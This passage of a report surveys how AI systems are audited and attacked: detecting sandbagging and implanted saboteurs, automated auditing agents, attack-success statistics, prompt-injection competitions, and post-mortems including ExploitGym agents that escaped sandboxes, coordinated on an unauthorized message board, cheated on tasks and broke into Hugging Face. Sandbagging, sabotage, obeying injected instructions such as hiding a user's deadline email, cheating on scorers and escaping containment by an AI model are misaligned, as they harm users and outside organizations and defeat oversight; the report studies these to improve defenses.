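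The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives caused false alarms. Further training worked better, and training on just one correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both sandbaggers. However, it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a model on a few correct answers before measuring its abilities, without first trying to find out whether it sandbags. The answers must come from the same test, because training on other tests didn't work. This supports Casper and colleagues' premise about further training more than their premise about internal activity.

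### Auditors who could read the training data

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an auditor the information that AuditBench withheld. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can use harmless-looking data to remove the safeguards. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, could question the original and fine-tuned models, read the customer's data, or do both, and then rated the risk from 0 to 10. The team tested it on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools.

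| What the agent could do | Harmful cases caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Both | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.79 |
| Both, and run a safety benchmark adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All of these, with summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.81 |

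Questioning the models did little better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5, because most of the harmful ones misbehaved only when a prompt had a particular form. An agent that had read the data could often work out the form and test for it. The data also made the safety benchmark more useful, which supports the premise that outside-the-box access helps auditors design better tests.

The headline figure of 56.2 percent depends heavily on a single audit. Each set of tools went through 100 audits of benign models, so a 1 percent false alarm rate allows one false alarm. Allowing it raised the number of harmful cases caught by the full set of tools from 10 to 90 out of 160. AUC is a steadier measure, and by AUC the full set did worse than reading the data alone, so more tools didn't always help, as in AuditBench.

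Some attacks were also hard to spot by reading a few examples, including one in which only 1 percent of the data was harmful. A customer's fine-tuning data is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a pre-training dataset, so the result doesn't show that an agent could audit the earlier stages this way.

### Automated auditors in use

Anthropic uses automated auditors to examine its own models before release. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them. The first, an investigator, looks for the cause of a model's odd behavior using chat, data analysis and the model's internal activity. In one example, the internal activity suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this by testing. The second writes tests, 88 percent of which measured what they were supposed to. The third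 holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviors.

The investigator agent also tried to find a hidden goal in a model, a challenge Anthropic had earlier set for human researchers. Three of the four human teams had succeeded. The agent found the goal in only 10 to 13 percent of single investigations, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, and pooling several investigations raised the success rate to 42 percent.

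Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that works similarly. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore, and an auditing agent acts it out with the model, playing the user and inventing tools and their results. The agent can also rewind the conversation and try something else. The software then picks out the most worrying transcripts. With 111 instructions, Petri drew deception and attempts to undermine oversight from 14 leading models.

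Those were ordinary models, so the results don't show how much Petri missed. AuditBench provides some evidence. An agent with Petri's transcripts identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. But it identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60 with ordinary chat. The comparison is a little unfair to Petri because AuditBench used Petri's standard instructions, which focus on high-stakes sabotage.

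A blind audit at Anthropic came closer to Petri's intended use. Claude models help develop their successors, so a model that sabotaged this work could damage the next one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two benign ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from roughly 700 instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results.

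The researcher identified all five models correctly and was more than 97 percent confident about each saboteur. Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always noted the sabotage, but these warnings were lost among thousands of transcripts, many showing milder misbehavior. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and Treutlein and colleagues think Petri would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with a released model. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what they were doing, so the test was easy in that respect.

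### Implanted and natural behaviors

Implanted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, while a behavior that develops throughout training may leave more diffuse traces. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that their saboteur models admitted their goal partly because of how the team had trained them. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might resist the training that worked on their models.

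Planted faults may also be harder to find than accidental ones, which don't usually come with training against admitting them. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it in writing, so the auditors had no written plans to read. A model that wrote out such plans might be easier to catch.

A model may also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. A later add-on, Dish, can run tests with the system prompt and surrounding software the model has in real use, which Anthropic says makes the tests far more realistic. In most of these blind audits, the researchers had trained a behavior to appear under conditions they chose, which didn't include whether the model recognized a test. The audits' success rates therefore don't show how often an audit would catch a model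 that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it.

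## Adversarial tests of models and of the products built on them

Anyone who can send a prompt can attack a model, whereas outsiders rarely get to see a developer's training data or a model's weights. Companies, governments and thousands of volunteers now test models this way, and their methods are more mature than those for any other stage of the pipeline. They usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden result. Two testers can get very different rates from the same chatbot, depending on how they count attempts, who judges the answers, and whether they attack the bare model or the whole product.

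### A test campaign from policy to retest

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether customers can talk its chatbot into refunds they aren't entitled to. The test campaign starts with a policy on what the chatbot must not do. "No improper refunds" is too vague, because testers will disagree about whether a goodwill voucher counts. A usable rule might forbid the chatbot from promising or paying money for any order outside the 30-day refund period.

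The testers then write a *threat model*, a description of the attacker and what the attacker can do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask that it include exact criteria for success, the range of goals from which the test cases come, and the conditions of the attack. The retailer might define the attacker as a customer with one account, no technical knowledge and a free evening. The testers would then learn little about how well the product withstands a professional fraudster with a thousand accounts.

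Next, people or programs write the attacks. One program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes a model comply when the attacker adds it to a request. Other programs have a second language model write the attacks and revise them after each refusal, much as the automated auditors for hidden behavior do. PyRIT, a free tool from Microsoft, can disguise a request in various encodings, run an attack over several turns and score the replies. But handwritten attacks remain competitive. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's red team, reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. Gradient methods also need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't offer.

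A person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model then judges which attempts succeeded. Microsoft's team finds language models good enough at spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team uses human experts.

After the testers count the successful attacks, the engineers make repairs. They might train the model further, add a filter, or take away the chatbot's power to issue refunds. The testers then repeat the old attacks and try new ones, since defenses tested only against fixed attacks tend to fail against adaptive ones. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several of these rounds, which it calls break-fix cycles, and warns that a repair can introduce a new fault.

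A retest also has to allow for chance. If an attack works half the time, one failed rerun is little evidence that the flaw was fixed. If the flaw were still there, five reruns in a row would fail only about 3 percent of the time.

### From 1 percent to 63 percent

Suppose each attempt to get an improper refund has a 1 percent chance of working, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

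1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

One tester could report a success rate of 1 percent and another a rate of 63 percent, and both would be right. The retailer should use the rate that fits its threat model. The 63 percent figure is the better guide if a customer can keep trying all evening without penalty. Blocking an account after three refused claims would reduce the attacker's chance to about 3 percent without any change to the model.

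Real attack attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63 percent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after a hundred. The measured rates are probably lower because the injections succeeded quickly in some situations and kept failing in others. Testers have to measure the hundred-attempt rate because they can't reliably calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

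### Rates that look comparable

Researchers often use success rates to claim that one attack is stronger than another, or that one model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that much of this evidence is unsound. Their main example is a study of Meta's Llama 2 that reported success rates of 89 percent for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31 percent for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies settings such as *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word.

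Generation Exploitation had many more chances to succeed than GCG. It sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got only one answer. If each answer to a request had a 1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries would be 98 percent, so a weak attack could have outperformed GCG.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests and 49 answers per setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature. To see how this can happen, suppose that 20 of the requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. A single try succeeds 20 percent of the time on average, and 49 tries still succeed on only 20 percent of the requests. If every request instead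 has a 20 percent chance, the average for a single try is the same, but 49 tries will succeed on nearly all of them. Higher temperatures moved the model part of the way from the first situation toward the second.

They also tried repeating requests to Llama 2 without a *jailbreak* (a trick for getting a model to do what it would normally refuse). They asked for 50 answers at high temperature to each of 160 requests from another study, and at least one answer succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88 percent on this model, and most had scored below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least do better than asking the same question 50 times.

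Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The original study had reported a success rate above 80 percent in this category for two OpenAI models and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy.

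Judges add errors of their own. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *f* the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will on average be

*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Two models can have different reported attack success rates even if half of all attacks succeed on both and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. If *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 on the first model, the reported rate is 46 percent. If *t* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.30 on the second, it is 60 percent. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. In a similar real case, researchers who tested Anthropic's Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often mistook one of its safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

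This criticism applies when someone turns the successful attacks into a rate and compares it with another rate. It doesn't undermine red teaming as a way to find faults.

### ASSERT, from a concept to a number

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, present a Microsoft tool that records the choices behind a rate in a written specification and then runs the test from it. Their case study measured how often a model avoids deceiving the user in conversation:

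1. The researchers describe the behavior and the setting in plain language. A language model breaks this down into patterns that someone could observe, such as inventing evidence, and marks each as acceptable or not. The researchers edit the list.
2. The tool turns the list into a rubric, which tells the judge what evidence to look for. The deception rubric had ten criteria. Six described behavior that must not appear, and four described behavior that must appear when the situation calls for it, such as admitting uncertainty.
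3. The researchers choose the test conditions. They crossed the six forbidden behaviors with four situations, such as a user who states something false or one who relies on the answer for a decision. With five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations, they had 120 test cases.
4. A language model plays the user and holds a six-turn conversation with the system in each scenario.
5. A judge, also a language model, decides which criteria apply to the conversation and whether it meets them. The conversation passes only if it meets all that apply.
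6. The tool reports the share of conversations that passed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 82 percent of the time. When the same judge scored the same conversations five more times, the result stayed between 81 and 83 percent. Generating new conversations from the same scenarios gave 82 to 87 percent. Two choices that a reader wouldn't see in the final number had larger effects. Using GPT-5.5 instead of xAI's Grok 4.3 to play the user and requiring the judge to have unambiguous evidence before flagging a fault each raised the pass rate above 90 percent.

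The choice of judge changed which model came out best:

| Judge | Pass rate of GPT-5.5 | Pass rate of Opus 4.7 | Pass rate of Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 each gave their own conversations the highest pass rate. Even when two judges gave similar pass rates, they often flagged different conversations. On GPT-5.5's conversations, their totals differed by only two points, but they both flagged only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged. Opus 4.7 more often flagged the model for giving in to mild pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged small factual errors.

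A more detailed rubric can also lower the pass rate, because each criterion adds another chance of failure, just as each repeated attack does. If a judge wrongly flags each criterion 2 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a faultless conversation with ten applicable criteria will fail 18 percent of the time.

Fogliato and colleagues advise against basing a release decision on a gap between two systems if changing the judge or another reasonable choice shifts the results by more than that gap. By that standard, their table doesn't show which of the three models is most honest. ASSERT makes such problems visible, but someone still has to decide which judge to trust. The result also covers only conversations the tool generated, and the retailer's customers may behave differently.

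### Auditors with AI assistants

ASSERT uses language models for nearly every role, with people editing the plans. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, instead had people run the tests with help from AI agents. The auditors, 71 students who mostly had never done red teaming, tested a shopping assistant much like the retailer's chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures alone and 12 minutes with the agents' help, and about half had the help first. One agent suggested attacks, a second pointed out possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report.

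The auditors' average success rate rose from 4.0 percent without help to 14.2 percent with it. Thirty auditors did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. With help, they also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. They looked for more kinds of failure too, but that increase was too small to be conclusive. Some said the suggestions helped them start, while others noticed they had begun to copy the suggestions' style.

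The rise in success is hard to interpret because the auditors decided for themselves what counted as a success while the second agent's opinion was on the screen. That agent flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, though the auditors counted only 51 as successful attacks. When it flagged an exchange, the auditor recorded the same type of failure 96 percent of the time. Auditors rated 43 percent of exchanges as high or critical in severity with AI help and 14 percent without it. They also submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. Some of the extra successes may therefore reflect auditors being more willing to call something a failure. Experts could settle the question by judging the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

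Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail. One wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair. Several also wanted to check the auditing agents, which are AI systems that need testing too, for instance to find out whether their attacks were up to date.

### Faults that appear when the parts come together

The retailer's chatbot also retrieves help pages, looks up orders, remembers earlier messages, passes text through filters and acts with certain permissions. An attacker can use any of these. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both standalone models and complete applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several faults that testing the model alone would not have exposed.

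One application processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, common video software. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the application's server to send requests to internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach. The language model played no part in the fault. The engineers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

In another operation, testers combined several weaknesses. They wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of the application's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material that the application would read, which made the model write a program using those functions. When the application ran the program, the program sent private user data to the testers. The model should not have written the program, but the data leaked because the application had permission to run it and to read the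 data.

Outside researchers found a subtler leak in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The services encrypted their answers but sent them in pieces whose lengths an eavesdropper could observe. The researchers could accurately reconstruct the text from the sequence of lengths. The fault was in how the services transmitted the answers, so better training of the models would not have helped.

Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users. It has posed as a grieving or suicidal person in long conversations to see how chatbots respond. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team requested 50 pictures for each of several prompts that didn't specify gender, such as one about a secretary and a boss, and labeled the people in them by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a harmless request produces it than when an attacker has to force it.

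The paper shows that the faults occur in commercial products, but it doesn't give a success rate or say how many of the products had each fault, so the retailer can't use it to estimate how likely its own chatbot is to have one. It advises assuming that a model that reads untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has had access to. The retailer can most reliably protect other customers' orders by giving the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's orders.

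### Two competitions to hijack AI agents

Gray Swan has run two large public competitions that do provide rates. In both, contestants tried to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second.

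| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |

The competitions used different models and scenarios, and the second defined success more strictly, so the similar rates in the last row don't show that agents failed to improve.

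In the first, contestants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read, such as a log file. The direct approach worked in 5.7 percent of sessions and the hidden one in 27.1 percent. For forbidden actions, such as making a prohibited purchase, the figures were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. Testing these models only through a chat window would have missed the more dangerous route. Overall, attacks succeeded in 12.7 percent of sessions but 3.4 percent of attempts, because a session could include many attempts.

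Every model broke every type of rule at least once. The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. The models failed on 20 to 60 percent of forbidden behaviors with one attempt per behavior, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. These rates are high partly because the organizers used only attacks that had already worked.

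In the second competition, attackers hid every attack in outside material, and in nearly every scenario they also had to keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message contains instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

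Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8 percent) than against those that operated a screen (3.1 percent) or wrote code (2.5 percent). At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. A later test used 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and they worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. One template, based on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds one good method can therefore reuse it widely, a risk that an average over all attempts doesn't show.

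The success rate here also depends on the denominator. Contestants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions.

Attacking was easier than in real use in some ways and harder in others. The contestants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker would seldom know. But they had only one turn, so the results don't cover attackers who plant an instruction in an agent's memory and wait. The tools and websites were mostly simulations or copies, so successful attacks harmed nobody, unlike in some other tests of AI agents.

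Several companies helped sponsor or design the competitions that tested their own models. Contestants saw the models under random names, which made it harder to favor one. Government institutes in Britain and the United States coordinated the judging in the first competition and received the full data from the second. The results are better evidence than a developer's private test, though they aren't fully independent of the developers.

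### What developers report about their own products

Anthropic has tested its browser agent with and without the protections that surround the model. In results Anthropic published for Opus 4.5, an attacker program that adapted to the agent's responses had 100 attempts in each test environment. It succeeded in 8.0 percent of attacks on the model alone, 7.6 percent with the product's old safeguards, and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The old safeguards added almost no protection, and Anthropic could learn this only by testing the agent both with and without them. In Microsoft's examples the finished product had faults that the model lacked, but here the product was safer than the model. A score for the model alone can therefore make the retailer's product look either safer or less safe than it is.

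VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked the later Opus 4.8's browser agent 31 percent of the time before safeguards engaged, a much higher rate than for Opus 4.5. That doesn't prove the newer model was worse, since a fair comparison would need the same scenarios, attacker and counting method.

Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/*n* rule, no successful attacks in 129 randomly chosen scenarios would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3 percent, and Anthropic didn't choose its scenarios at random from everything its customers do. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Both tests support Anthropic's statement that resistance to prompt injection was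 among the model's largest gains in safety for agents, but only the browser result could be taken to mean that the problem is solved.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison between its own models doesn't help the retailer choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 covered prompt injection in four settings and showed how attackers' success rate grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered one setting, used known attacks and reported a single score. Google had published no such test for its Gemini 3 models. A company that publishes a high attack success rate may have tested its model harder than one that publishes a low rate or none.

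TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concludes from OpenAI's results that GPT-5.6 had become better at resisting attacks in the user's own message, but that protection against instructions hidden in other material still depended on the controls around the model. The article recommends checking every tool call against what the logged-in user may do, and requiring human approval for payments. The retailer can test both controls itself. For example, it can instruct the model to refund someone else's order and confirm that the order system refuses even if the model attempts the refund.

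Figures from companies that sell testing tools need the same scrutiny. Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, reported that jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent in longer conversations. VentureBeat called this evaluation independent, but Promptfoo has a commercial interest in showing that simple tests miss a great deal. A large rise is plausible because a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. Its exact size depends on Promptfoo's prompts, judge and counting method, so another group would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on the figure.

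Outside evaluators often have too little time for that kind of work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had four business days with Astra before its release, NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results can vary for more reasons with each step from a model to a system to several agents working together. Product tests are closer to real use, but their scores are harder to reproduce.

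### How much of the pipeline the tools cover

Fogliato and colleagues describe ASSERT as running a test "end to end", meaning from the written specification to the final rate. It starts with a finished system and doesn't test the data or the training, and neither do the other tools for testing outputs. SAVAGE, the program that searches for the most damaging errors in tables, covers the opposite end of the pipeline.

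| Tool | Data and training | Model's outputs | Assembled product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVAGE | Corrupts the data and retrains the model | Scores predictions, not generated text | Not covered |
| PyRIT | Not covered | Attacks and scores them | Covers products that testers connect to it |
| ASSERT | Not covered | Generates conversations and judges them | Can include real or simulated tools |
| Second competition's test kit | Not covered | Checks what the agent does and tells the user | Simulates tools, code projects and web pages |

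None of these tools tests data, training and deployment in one run. To do that, researchers would have to extend a fault-propagation experiment by building a product around the trained model and attacking it. Hu and colleagues came close with their command-line agents, but those were small models without the filters, permissions and users of a real product. A developer could run this test on a small model, but would then have to show that the result holds for the large model it sells.

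*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024), a survey of how the AI industry used red-teaming, calls the practice valuable but warns that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". The retailer would be doing this if it attacked its chatbot for a week and then told customers that the whole system was safe, including the training data that nobody on its staff had seen.

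## What failures in use reveal about stages that were not tested

Planted faults and staged attacks show how a pipeline could fail. After a real failure, the company responsible sometimes publishes a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and why earlier tests missed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed post-mortems on four failures: a flattering chatbot, a set of faulty servers, and two series of break-ins by AI agents during tests of their hacking skills.

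### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

The fault arose in post-training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

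Two changes that each pass testing alone can cause a failure together. Suppose training gives a frank answer three points more than a flattering one, and the developer makes two changes that each shift the balance two points toward flattery. The frank answer still scores one point higher after either change alone, but one point lower after both. Engineers who tested each change separately would approve both.

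OpenAI did test the combined model, which generally did well on prepared questions about mathematics, coding and personality. Safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it. Like the new reward signal, the A/B test relied on users' approval, so a model trained to please people would do well on both.

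Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered delaying the release over their concerns but launched because the numbers were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when the evidence is hard to measure.

Testing the finished model on conversations where agreeing with the user is the wrong response might have caught the fault before release. The case therefore supports better tests of the finished model more than inspection of earlier stages. A reviewer of the reward signals might have suspected the thumbs-up ratings were a problem, but would still have needed the combined model to see how the changes interacted.

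### Three bugs between the model and its users

A sound model can also give bad answers if the servers that run it are faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded answers from Claude models in August and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 5, it affected 0.8 percent of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then raised the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters.

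The third bug surfaced when engineers removed an old workaround, believing they had fixed the problem behind it. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the software that picks out the most probable next tokens. Without the workaround, that software sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Anthropic had checked its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Small faults are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose misrouting a request makes a wrong answer 10 percentage points more likely. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points. On a 1,000-question benchmark where the model scores about 90 percent, chance alone typically moves the score by about a point. Even if 16 percent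 of requests were misrouted, accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points.

Users noticed the bugs first and began complaining in early August. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and the complaints pointed to no single cause. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the third bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

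No test of the weights could have found these bugs. Anthropic has since written evaluations that better distinguish a working server from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. The retailer would need similar tests of its own, because the same model can perform differently depending on which supplier serves it. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected less than 0.0004 percent on Google's.

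### Agents that broke out of an evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It used ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". The agents ran in *sandboxes*, isolated computer environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards included in its customers' versions to measure the models' full abilities.

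The agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

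OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorized message board. About 700 agents joined the attack.

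Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the flag by cheating, but after reading about ExploitGym online, they reasoned that its automatic scorer would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that scorer. The version OpenAI was using didn't have this check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

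The impossible tasks were a fault in the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. This doesn't prove that impossibility caused the cheating, since agents also tended to cheat more when they had longer to work. But checking that every task had a solution would have removed many of the situations in which agents cheated.

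OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents exploited a combination of previously unknown flaws in the package service. A more demanding test would have had a capable model attack the sandbox under close supervision, and OpenAI is now building automated tests of this kind.

OpenAI also had software that looks for misconduct in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes while it works. OpenAI did not run it on the evaluations involved. The company had focused on the training and internal use of its leading models, which it considered the highest-risk work.

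People missed warnings as well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access without permission. On June 27, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On July 4, heavy activity by agents knocked out the package service, and the investigation found that the agents had taken administrative control of it. OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. By July 8, agents had built a new message board. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

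### Why the test environment belongs to the pipeline

The attack on Hugging Face shows why lists of pipeline stages need to include the test environment, though they usually treat testing as something people do to a stage. The agents harmed another company before any product existed, so a check at deployment would have come too late. A test environment may also run a developer's most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

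Faults in such an environment can also affect what the model learns. OpenAI trains models in sandboxes like the ones it uses for evaluation, and the research model was in training while agents had unintended access to the internet and to one another. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model, it found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings and shared information through unauthorized channels. Some of this behavior had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur. The weakness in the environment probably helped teach the model a habit that it then showed in a different test.

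In OpenAI's first experiments after the incident, models also compromised infrastructure less than one hundredth as often on ExploitGym tasks when they had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The evaluation was therefore riskier than the deployed product would have been, and its results would exaggerate how often customers' agents do this.

### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed, then a fourth

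OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the access.

An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

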